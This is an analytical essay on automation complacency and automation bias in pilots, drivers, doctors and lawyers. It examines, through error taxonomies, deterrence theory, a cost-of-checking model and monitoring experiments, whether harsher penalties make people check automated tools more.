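# Automation complacency and whether penalties deter the errors it causes

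## What automation complacency is and what a penalty would have to change

Automation complacency is the habit of monitoring an automated system less than the situation warrants, so that a person misses its failures or notices them late. It occurs wherever a machine does most of a job and a person stays responsible for the result, such as on flight decks, in hospitals, in self-steering cars supervised by a driver, and lately in law offices that use AI to draft court filings. When such an error causes harm, a common response is to punish the person who should have caught it. Whether the punishment prevents further errors depends a good deal on what, if anything, that person was thinking about just before the error.

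A driver on an unfamiliar motorway has been using a navigation aid for two hours, and it has announced every turn correctly. Near the destination, the aid's map is out of date, so it gives no instruction and the driver misses a clearly signed exit. Researchers call this an omission error, a failure to act because the tool gave no alert. In the next town, the aid directs the driver into a street that has become one-way since the map was made, and the driver turns in past the no-entry sign. This is a commission error, following a tool's wrong advice despite available contrary information. Without the aid, the driver would probably have read both signs.

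General safety work uses "omission" and "commission" more loosely. HSE, Britain's regulator of workplace safety, defines an omission as any missed step in a task and a commission as any wrong action, such as using the wrong control. In automation research, the definition of an omission includes the tool's silence, and the definition of a commission includes its advice.

### Complacency and automation bias

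In 1976, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, gave an early definition of complacency. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes it as "self-satisfaction" that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of ...". Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events. The definition combines a feeling, a belief and a behaviour, but an investigator can observe only the behaviour.

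Later definitions mostly leave out the feeling. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that the definitions share three features: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person does so less often than some standard requires, and performance visibly suffers as a result. The standard is hard to set, because checking takes time and a tool that is nearly always right does not warrant constant checking. And because the third feature requires a visible effect on performance, a person can monitor badly for years without anyone recording it if the tool never fails. Some critics doubt that "complacency" explains anything beyond the missed failure itself.

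Psychologists have built a questionnaire to measure a person's potential for complacency, with items about trust in machines such as cash dispensers. Gawron describes a NASA experiment from 2001 in which 40 students watched an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks by hand. Students who scored high on the questionnaire monitored worse. But their scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with their scores on a second questionnaire, about everyday absent-mindedness, which asks, for example, how often one fails to notice signposts. The complacency questionnaire may therefore partly measure a general tendency for attention to slip, rather than an attitude to machines. A study of 40 students is too small to settle this, but the difference matters for punishment, because a threat can presumably change an attitude more easily than it can cure absent-mindedness.

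Automation bias is using a tool's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, measures it with a method taken from an earlier review. People first give their own answer, then see the tool's output, and researchers count how often a wrong output leads them to abandon a right answer. This isolates the tool's influence, but it captures only commission errors, because people have no suggestion to switch to when the tool gives no output.

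Researchers long studied automation complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. When other tasks compete for a person's limited attention, the automated task gets less of it because it seems to need no supervision. The person then either does not look at the raw information or looks at it without taking it in. This results in an omission error if the tool has missed something, or a commission error if it has given wrong advice. Their review found both complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias.

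That last finding matters for penalties because a penalty usually backs up an existing instruction. The driver already knows to read road signs. A penalty might help if instructions fail because people do not take them seriously, but it is hard to see what it would add if they fail because attention drifts without the person noticing.

There is evidence for each reading. Gawron summarises a study of 143 incidents that the NASA system received between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on the automation. This fits the attention account. But *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that automation bias also appears when people have only one task, possibly because the tool's output is laborious to verify. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation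 task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort is more encouraging for the case for penalties, because people who skip a correction to avoid the effort are responding to a disincentive, and a penalty would give them an incentive to make it.

### Which errors involve a choice

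The psychologist James Reason classified human failures by what the person intended, and his classes help show what the threat of a penalty could change. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he calls an error a slip or a lapse if the person's actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they did but the plan was wrong. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. Violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule, are a separate class.

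The threat of a penalty can't deter slips and lapses, because the person makes no decision that it could influence. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker along a route they normally drove in a single-decker. The bus hit a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck, and six people died. The driver told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." To consider a penalty for hitting the bridge, the driver would first have had to think about the height of the bus, and that thought alone would have been enough to prevent the crash.

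Much automation complacency looks like this. Reason's chapter describes train drivers who see a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that spot, and inspectors who overlook a defect because they did not expect a problem in that location. No automation is involved in either case, only a long run of uneventful experience. A reliable tool manufactures such experience in bulk. (Reliability here means the share of cases in which the tool is right.)

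A person who makes a mistake has made a decision, but believes it is the right one. Reason's example is a family doctor who, during a flu epidemic, takes a child's fever for flu when the child has meningitis. The doctor has applied a normally good rule and missed the sign that it does not hold here. "If the aid is silent, carry on" is a similar rule, and it works for the driver on almost every mile. The threat of a penalty might lead someone to test the rule more often, but only if they suspect that it might fail, because otherwise they see no risk of being penalized.

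Other mistakes come from ignorance, as when a junior doctor does not know that patients with kidney disease need a lower dose of a drug, or a lawyer does not know that a chatbot can invent court cases. Fear of a sanction could conceivably lead the lawyer to find out, but telling the lawyer is easier, and HSE accordingly names training as the key remedy for mistakes. It recommends better design for slips and lapses, since training cannot eliminate them.

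A penalty can influence violations because they involve a choice. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour* (Reason) explains that violations are usually deliberate but not malicious, since the person intends the breach but not the harm that occasionally follows. A driver who reads messages because the car is holding its lane has made such a choice, and so has a lawyer who knows that someone must look up every citation but files the document anyway. An earlier paper, *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995), calls errors "information-handling problems" and violations "motivational problems", and a penalty acts on motivation. There are also other remedies for violations. HSE suggests designing them out, raising the chance of detection and explaining the reasons for the rule. It also warns that people often take mistakes due to poor training for violations, in which case the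 penalty falls on someone who did not choose to break a rule.

This scheme is hard to apply to automation complacency because the same missed exit can belong to any of the classes, and an earlier choice can lead to a lapse. A driver who misses a sign unintentionally may have chosen, an hour earlier, to stop reading signs or to take a phone call. Reason himself grants that professionals in risky work have a duty of care, which requires them to be especially vigilant in circumstances known to provoke error. The best case for penalties starts from this concession. Even if the threat of a penalty can't prevent a lapse directly, it may still persuade people to put the phone away, set up a routine of checks, or leave the tool switched off.

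Reason (2000), in *Human error*, is sceptical of penalties. He lists disciplinary measures and the threat of litigation among the standard remedies of the "person approach", which attributes an accident to the carelessness or weak motivation of whoever was nearest to it. He contrasts this with a "system approach", which expects people to err and builds defences around them. He cites a finding from aviation maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless, and argues that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000) likewise argues that blaming one person for a medical error leaves the contributing factors in place, so the error is likely to recur.

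These are good arguments, but neither is a test of whether people make fewer errors under threat. The 90% figure comes from a single line of work and depends on someone's judgement of blame, and it still leaves 10% of lapses that discipline could address. The argument from recurrence is a strong reason to doubt that sacking one careless nurse will make a ward safe, but it is weaker against a threat that every nurse there knows about, because that threat is part of the conditions they all work under.

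### What deterrence requires

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US Department of Justice, describes it as "a theory of choice" in which people balance the benefits of a crime against its costs. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin lists the three properties of punishment that theorists since the eighteenth century have thought important. Certainty is the probability that a sanction follows the act, severity is how harsh the sanction is, and celerity is how soon it comes. He also distinguishes general deterrence, the threat's effect on anyone who might commit the act, from specific deterrence, the punishment's effect on the later conduct of the person punished.

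For crime, the evidence suggests that the certainty of punishment, and in particular of getting caught, deters more than its severity. Nagin reviews five studies that he finds convincing. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and two studies of young people passing into the harsher adult courts found no convincing drop in offending. Under California's "three strikes" law, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious offence, but the cost probably far exceeded the benefit. In the fifth study, a randomised trial on the payment of court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little, while a modest penalty can work if it is nearly certain.

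All of these people knew what they were doing, or at least could have known at the time. This is the first obstacle to applying the findings to automation complacency, and it may rule out applying them to slips and lapses.

A person who leaves a fine unpaid is in default whatever else happens, but a person who fails to check a good tool nearly always gets away with it, because the tool was right and nobody learns that the check was skipped. A sanction can follow only when the tool fails, the person misses the failure, and someone discovers it, usually because of the harm. The certainty of punishment for any single neglected check is therefore very low, and it falls as the tool improves. A harsher penalty increases severity, which has deterred least in research on crime, and does not change certainty. Celerity is also low, since a prosecution may take years while the effort of checking is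 immediate. Nagin notes, though, that researchers have paid far less attention to celerity and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory.

It is also unclear whom a penalty would deter. A pilot or doctor who missed a failure that killed someone has already had about as harsh a lesson as experience can give, and may mind losing colleagues' respect more than any fine. (Nagin thinks such informal consequences help explain why the risk of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.) So the case for an individual penalty, meaning a fine, prosecution, loss of licence or other sanction on the person who used the tool, has to rest mainly on general deterrence. Other pilots and doctors must hear of the penalty, believe it could happen to them, and check more as a result, even while their own tools keep working well.

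Two open questions therefore need separate answers: how far reliance on a tool lowers vigilance, and whether a harsher individual penalty restores it. Experiments can show that reliance or a threat causes people to check differently, but the stakes are far below a prison sentence. Field observation shows what people do at work or on the road but seldom isolates the cause. Surveys record what people believe about the risks and the penalties. Case records show how particular errors happened and what punishment followed, but they miss the far more numerous occasions when someone failed to check and nothing went wrong.

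## A model of when checking the tool pays and what a harsher penalty changes

The case for penalties depends on users noticing that they can either check the tool or trust it, and weighing the consequences. This model starts by assuming that they do. The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people decide whether to commit crimes in this way. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, reduce Becker's model to one condition: a crime is worthwhile if the gain from it exceeds the punishment multiplied by the probability of detection. Skipping a check is not usually a crime, but the same calculation applies with one extra term, the probability that the tool is wrong, because a skipped check does no damage otherwise.

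### The smallest penalty that prompts a check

Suppose a check costs the user c, counting time and effort in money. The tool errs with probability e. If the user lets an error through, someone discovers and punishes it with probability p, and the penalty is F. Assume for now that a check always finds the error. A user who skips the check faces an expected penalty of e × p × F, while a user who checks pays c and faces no penalty. Checking therefore pays when

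e × p × F > c,

which means that the penalty has to exceed c/(e × p).

Suppose a check takes $50 worth of a lawyer's time and one uncaught error in five leads to a penalty, so p is 0.2. If the tool gets 10% of its answers wrong, the penalty has to exceed 50/(0.1 × 0.2), or $2,500, to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% the threshold is $25,000, and at 0.1% it is $250,000. Because the threshold rises tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold, a penalty that was large enough to keep the lawyer checking may be far too small once the tool improves.

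Suppose the user believes the tool errs 0.1% of the time when it really errs 1% of the time. This is reassurance, in which a person lowers their estimate of risk because a tool is present, silent or confident. At the true error rate, a $25,000 penalty amounts to an expected $50 per skipped check, which equals the cost of checking. The reassured user expects only 0.001 × 0.2 × $25,000, or $5, which is too little to prompt a check. The penalty would have to rise to $250,000 to make up for the mistaken belief.

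| Tool's true error rate | Smallest penalty that works | Smallest penalty if the user believes the tool errs a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 1% | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.1% | $250,000 | $2,500,000 |

A user can easily be wrong about e by a factor of ten. A tool that errs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 answers in a row right. By a rule of thumb that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses for AI drafts, a user would need a record of about 3,000 checked answers without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, and few people keep such a record.

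Lijo also tested the effect of a false belief, on AI reviewers rather than people. A language model checked short financial briefs that another model had drafted, each containing nine figures. The reviewer's instructions said that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and that an error reaching the client would waste 10 hours, so checking every figure saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. No error got through when the instructions gave the true rate. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. The instructions had set up the arithmetic for the reviewer, so the experiment confirms the logic of this section's model but doesn't show whether people behave this way.

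### Users who care about the harm

Most users don't want to hurt anyone, whether or not they would get caught. Let H be the amount a user would give up to avoid causing the harm. The harm matters to this user even if nobody discovers the error, so p does not apply to it, and checking pays when

e × (p × F + H) > c.

At an error rate of 1%, a user whose H is above $5,000 checks without any penalty. A user whose H is $4,000 needs a penalty of only $5,000 to check, while an indifferent user needs $25,000. This helps explain why people do so much careful work without the threat of a penalty.

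But e multiplies H as well. If the user with an H of $4,000 comes to believe that the tool errs only 0.1% of the time, that concern is worth only $4 per skipped check, and the penalty would have to reach $230,000 to make checking worthwhile. Greater trust in the tool reduces the effects of conscience and fear of a penalty by the same proportion. A doctor can therefore stop checking without becoming any less conscientious, and adding a penalty at that point will have little effect unless it is very large.

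### Cheaper, likelier and weaker checks

The penalty is not the only term that can be changed. At an error rate of 1%, raising p from 0.2 to 1 lowers the threshold from $25,000 to $5,000, while cutting the cost of a check from $50 to $5 with p still at 0.2 lowers it to $2,500. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, suggests that the cost of checking may limit the use of these tools more than their error rate does. It advises buyers to ask whether a tool can detect its own errors and whether they can trace its citations. A link that opens the cited passage lowers c for every user, including those unaware of the penalty.

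In the formula, doubling the certainty of punishment has exactly the same effect as doubling its severity. Research on crime has found otherwise, and the formula doesn't explain the difference. Becker concluded from the trade-off between the two that the best deterrent combines the maximum penalty with the minimum of detection, as Spengler summarises in a paper on corruption. This combination is attractive because detection costs money, while a heavier fine costs the state almost nothing to announce.

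People can miss a failure while looking straight at it, so the assumption that a check always finds the error is generous. If a check finds the error with probability d, the threshold becomes c/(d × e × p). In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) build a more elaborate model of this kind and illustrate it with one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. They infer that the clinician's checking caught about 9% of the AI's errors. At that rate, the $25,000 threshold would rise to about $270,000. The estimate is very fragile because it depends on a difference of one case. The clinician got 15 cases entirely right with the AI's help, and the AI alone got 14.

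Checking can also vary in thoroughness, from skimming a document to going through it line by line. Lijo treats it as a search with diminishing returns, which a sensible worker stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. In the worked example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and dealing with one that was missed takes 600. Checking then saves time only if the tool errs more than about 0.85% of the time. As long as the tool's error rate stays above that threshold, improving the tool saves time but leaves the error rate in the finished work at a constant 0.85%, because the worker checks less.

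In this model, if the worker loses 1,200 minutes instead of 600 for each error that gets out, the rate at which errors get out falls from 0.85% to about 0.42%. The heavier penalty only has this effect if the worker bears the loss, and in practice someone else often does.

If people check either everything or nothing, a more accurate tool can let more errors through. Under a $25,000 penalty, users check a tool that errs slightly more than 1% of the time and catch every error. Once the error rate drops to 0.9%, they stop checking, and 9 answers in every 1,000 go out wrong. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, describes how a system that is right 99.99% of the time can be worse than one that is right 99% of the time if its users become complacent, until further improvement makes up for the lost checking. Lijo's AI reviewers came close to checking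 all or nothing. When they knew the true error rate, they looked up either no figures or all nine in 96% of reviews. Huang and colleagues find in theory that a slight difference in how well a worker can verify may determine whether the worker verifies at all.

### Rational neglect and blame

Most of the users in these examples who skip a check are behaving reasonably. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, based an argument about complacency on this point in 2000. An operator with several displays to watch can look at only one at a time, so looking at a reliable system takes attention away from the others. The best strategy is to check a system only occasionally if it rarely fails, but the operator will then sometimes miss a failure that comes and goes between looks. If a warning stays on a display for 10 minutes and the best strategy is to look every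 30 minutes, an operator who follows that strategy perfectly will miss two warnings out of three.

Moray and Inagaki conclude that complacency must mean sampling less often than is optimal, and that a missed failure alone does not prove it. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

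To assign blame by this standard, an investigator would have to establish how often the operator looked and how often the operator should have looked, but after an accident the investigator may know only that the operator missed something. The optimal rate of checking is also open to dispute. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, and finds that it should be the same however reliable the automation is. In the threshold model, the optimal rate depends almost entirely on reliability. When the sampling model was applied to earlier data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved with time, which counts against the idea that they were growing complacent.

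The user's best choice can also differ from what is best for everyone affected. Suppose an uncaught error does $100,000 of damage to a third party. With a tool that errs 0.1% of the time, a $50 check prevents $100 of expected damage, so the user should check. But if the penalty is $25,000 and p is 0.2, the user's expected penalty is only $5, and even a user with no bias or false beliefs will skip the check. Huang and colleagues model this gap between workers and an institution, which usually loses more from a failure than the worker does. They show that perfectly rational workers can then rely on the AI so much that the institution would be better off without it.

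The best economic argument for a penalty is that it can close this gap. If F equals the damage divided by p, which is $500,000 here, the user stands to lose as much as the victim and will check whenever the check is worth its cost. Such a penalty puts a price on neglect, so the argument for it doesn't depend on showing that the user was lazy or careless.

Aerossurance also reports that Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposes dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and tolerated it. In the model, someone who doesn't perceive the risk underestimates e, and someone who tolerates it finds p × F too small to bother about. A heavier penalty is aimed at tolerance. It can make up for a failure of perception only if the increase is large enough to offset the misjudgement, as when a tenfold misjudgement required a tenfold increase.

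It can be hard to tell the two apart afterwards. In May 2015, a team of track workers near Doncaster, England, had a near miss with a train while walking back after lunch on a line that was still open. They had walked back from their work site safely earlier, also with trains running, and assumed they could do so again. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. No automation was involved, but the workers were risking their own lives, so the lack of a penalty is unlikely to explain their mistake.

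### When someone has to inspect

An employer or regulator could also punish the skipped check itself, whether or not the tool was right that day. The user's incentive to check would then not depend on the tool's error rate, so even a user who is certain that the tool is right would have a reason to check. If a check costs $50 and the penalty for skipping it is $5,000, inspecting just over one task in a hundred is enough to make checking worthwhile. But inspections also cost money, and inspectors have incentives of their own.

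*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) reaches its conclusion by modelling crime as a game between criminals and the police. To apply this "inspection game" to checking a tool, suppose that skipping a check saves the user $50, an inspection costs the inspector $100, and catching a skipped check is worth $500 to the inspector. If users skip more than 20% of their checks, the average inspection brings in more than the $100 it costs, so inspectors inspect everything. Users notice and stop skipping. Inspections then catch nothing, so inspectors stop, and users start skipping again.

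The only stable outcome is one in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. In Rauhut and Junker's formulas, the skip rate then equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch (100/500, or 20%), and the inspection rate equals the gain from skipping divided by the penalty (50/5,000, or 1%).

If the penalty doubles to $10,000, skipping at first becomes a bad bet and users do less of it. Inspections then become less rewarding, so inspectors cut back until skipping is an even bet again, at an inspection rate of 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The skip rate returns to 20% because it depends on the inspector's cost and reward, which haven't changed. The harsher penalty has halved the inspection rate without making users more careful. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives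 change only what the other side does.

The result fails when the inspection rate is fixed, and this is the most important objection for automated tools. If the rate stays at 1%, doubling the penalty raises the expected cost of a skipped check from $50 to $100, and a calculating user stops skipping. Spengler likewise argues that Becker's conclusion holds only if the chance of detection does not depend on someone's strategy. Software that logs every check, or a camera that records where a driver is looking, keeps running at the same rate even when it finds no violations. Investigators also usually examine a fatal crash even if the last few operators turned out to be careful. Even if inspectors do respond to incentives, automation reduces skipping by making inspection cheaper. If an inspection costs $10 instead of $100, the skip rate settles at 2%.

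People are also less calculating than the game requires. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version of it in Leipzig. Some participants could gain 5 points by stealing from one another, while the victim lost 10. Others could spend 5 points to inspect them and earn 10 for catching a thief. The penalty was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In theory, the heavier penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment*, reports that theft fell by about 21 percentage points and inspections by about 15.

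Inspectors did slacken, as Tsebelis predicted, but much less than fully rational inspectors would have, and the heavier penalty deterred theft. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not fully rational. The result is among the more encouraging for advocates of harsher penalties, although the penalty had to quadruple to produce it. Every thief also knew that they were stealing and learned after each round whether anyone had inspected them, whereas a user who has drifted into trusting a tool gets no such reminder.

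Theorists have also revised the game. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke the payoffs down into parts, reconstructed them from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title using evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population.

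Other work suggests that a harsher penalty can backfire. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an authority delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. Raising the expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it reduces how much monitoring the authority can get the agent to do. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) suggests that higher fines may make people less willing to punish when the law is uncertain. This is a concern with automated tools because it is often debatable whether a missed failure was anyone's fault. If doubling a $25,000 penalty causes judges or managers to impose it half as often, the user's expected penalty does not change.

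Huang and colleagues consider paying people to check instead. In their model, rewarding verification that the institution can observe leads more workers to verify and shrinks the range of workers whose output gets worse with AI. Like a penalty for skipping the check, the reward applies whether or not the tool is wrong. It also has the same main weakness, because the institution can log that someone opened the source but not that they read it.

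### Fines nobody can pay and lapses nobody chose

Becker's combination of rare detection and very large fines is limited because people cannot lose more than they have, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. A user with $60,000 in savings can lose only $60,000 to a $250,000 fine. With p at 0.2, this user stands to lose at most $12,000 on average for each uncaught error, so a $50 check is worthwhile only if the tool errs more than about 0.4% of the time. If the tool is more reliable than that, no fine is large enough to justify the check. If the user also underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten, even the largest fine won't persuade them to check unless the true rate is above about 4%.

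Prison and the loss of a licence can penalise a person by more than their savings, and a surgeon's licence may be worth millions in future earnings. Insurance weakens the penalty, as does an employer who pays the fine. A penalty can also drive people away from the tool. Huang and colleagues let the worker do the job by hand, and when the worker is more accurate than the AI, a heavier loss from failure makes this attractive to more people. That may be a good outcome, but it is a bad one if the tool is more accurate than the worker and people give it up only because the penalty singles out errors made with it.

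These calculations assume a user who considers whether to check, so they do not cover lapses of attention, whatever the size of F. But they can be used to value earlier choices that affect how likely a lapse is. For example, a pharmacist might handle 100 of the tool's answers in a shift, believe that it errs 0.1% of the time, and face the $25,000 penalty. A single check is not worth making, because it saves only $5, but the expected penalty over the shift is about $500. If leaving the phone in a locker prevents even a tenth of the uncaught errors, it is worth $50 to the pharmacist and takes almost no effort. A penalty much too small to prompt a check might therefore still encourage easy habits that make lapses rarer.

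### Predictions

If people decide roughly as the model describes, they should check less as a tool becomes more reliable, and they should respond to what they believe about its errors rather than to its true record. Letting them see the tool fail should increase checking more than a modest rise in the penalty would. Making checks take less time or effort should also increase checking, whatever the penalty.

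Penalties should work best where the tool errs often, checking takes little effort and users know they are skipping it. They should therefore work better on a lawyer using an error-prone chatbot than on a driver whose car has held its lane for a year. Users should check more carefully if they are accountable for how they checked than if they are accountable only for errors that are discovered. Harsher penalties should have more effect where detection is automatic than where it depends on people, who can become less vigilant.

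Pilots are a hard test of whether harsher penalties would help, because a missed failure can already kill them. A pilot who values their own life at $10 million should make a check that costs $50 whenever it has more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of averting a fatal crash. If pilots still miss failures that they had the time and information to catch, either they believe their instruments almost never fail or they aren't making a decision about whether to check. In both cases, the threat of prison would add very little.

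## Monitoring experiments with students, pilots and air traffic controllers

In an experiment, researchers can choose when the tool will fail, make sure the operator has the information to catch the failure, and show the same event to people without the tool. After an accident, investigators have to work out how often the operator looked at the instruments, usually from poor evidence. Many experiments on complacency use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer program that simulates cockpit workload but requires no knowledge of flying.

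A participant sits at a screen divided into windows. In one window, a target keeps drifting, and the participant has to hold it in the centre with a joystick, which takes almost constant attention. In another, fuel drains from two tanks, and the participant turns pumps on and off to keep the fuel at a set level. A third window shows gauges with pointers that waver around the middle. Occasionally a pointer strays too far, and an automated routine normally detects and corrects the fault. When the routine misses a fault, the participant has to notice the pointer and press a key.

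*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people did these tasks for four half-hour sessions. For some participants the routine caught the same share of faults throughout, and for others it switched between a low and a high share every 10 minutes. Participants detected 33% of the constant routine's failures and 82% of the changeable one's. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were the only task, participants caught nearly every failure, regardless of the routine's reliability.

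The participants could evidently read the gauges well enough, but they missed failures when they also had to track a target and fill tanks. The gap between the two groups is harder to explain if users weigh the odds, because such users would check a bad tool more than a good one. The constant routine was reliable for some participants and unreliable for others, and the changeable one alternated between the two, so average reliability can't explain the gap. A constant routine, whether reliable or not, seems to let people settle into a habit of rarely checking it, while a changeable one keeps disrupting that habit.

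These participants had many failures to find. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail just once in a session, which is closer to how real equipment behaves. Many of the people who had other tasks missed the failure, and more missed it when it came late in the session than when it came early.

An older experiment had found almost no effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, and the students had to find pairs flying at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these pairs, but it missed one in the first half-hour and another near the end. The 20 students with the aid had 40 chances between them to find the missed pairs and found 35.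 The 20 without it found 36 out of 40 for the same two pairs.

Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the opposite. They suggested that the students stayed alert because the instructions had described them as a backup to the computer, and students in such experiments tend to take their roles seriously. If so, reminding people of their duties might keep them vigilant. A more likely cause is that the students had nothing else to attend to, a condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues also found very good monitoring. The task also allowed slow responses, because a pair stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds. Students with the aid took 28 seconds on average to find the first pair it missed, twice as long as students without it. On equipment that gives an operator only 10 seconds, many of those slow detections would have counted as misses.

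### Missed events and wrong advice

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both omission and commission errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students beforehand that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

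Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. (The 3% may flatter the unaided group a little, because Skitka's team counted any response to those events as noticing, even a wrong one. But the same rule applied to both groups.)

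Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for students without it, because its correct announcements prevented more errors than its failures caused. A penalty that frightened these students into switching the aid off would have made them less accurate.

The students estimated afterwards that the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. This counts against the explanation that they missed events because they trusted the aid too much. In the terms of the threshold model, they believed e was about three times its true value, which should have led them to check more. However, an estimate given in answer to a question at the end of a session may not match what a student believed while tracking a target with a joystick. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors,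 as the model predicts. But people who catch a wrong instruction are also likely to remember it, so the estimate may be a result of good checking and not its cause.

Another questionnaire finding is more encouraging for advocates of penalties. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation was quite strong (0.66) for following wrong instructions. Skitka's explanations in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) include "social loafing", the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, with the computer as a member of the group. If this is right, a penalty might remind people that they are still responsible. But students with the aid reported making as much effort as students without it, so if they were slacking, most of them don't seem to have noticed.

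Skitka's team then tested gentler reminders on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. They told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. For half of them, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every instruction. Neither the reminders nor the presence of a second person made a significant difference to either kind of error. The co-pilots were told to help watch the display, but they also had a competing task, solving multiplication problems. Skitka cites earlier work in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes as people working alone. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concludes that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

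One measure that helped was teaching some students during training what omission and commission errors are and how people come to make them. They followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else, perhaps because a forewarned person can be suspicious of a wrong instruction but has nothing to suspect when the system gives none.

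The failure of the "must verify" order weakens the case for penalties but does not refute it, because the students lost nothing by ignoring the order.

### Pilots and controllers in simulators

Professionals might be expected to do better than students, who have no licence to lose and only a few minutes' training. The first evidence on pilots came from a NASA simulator with electronic checklists. Degani and Palmer (1991) describe two versions in *Electronic checklists*. In one, the crew had to acknowledge each completed item, and in the other the system sensed completed items and ticked them off. Some crews used paper instead.

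Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied crews' decisions in a simulation that involved an engine shutdown. Aviation Today reports that 75% of crews with the self-ticking checklist shut an engine down, compared with 25% of those with paper. Degani and Palmer had only twelve crews for all three checklists. If the engine decision came from the same crews, split evenly, these figures represent three crews out of four and one out of four. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about half the time if the checklist made no difference.

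Stronger evidence came from a later simulation in which professional pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that occurred without an alert. At another point, the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators would show a real fire. None of these indicators showed one, but every pilot, or virtually every pilot according to Aviation Today, shut the engine down.

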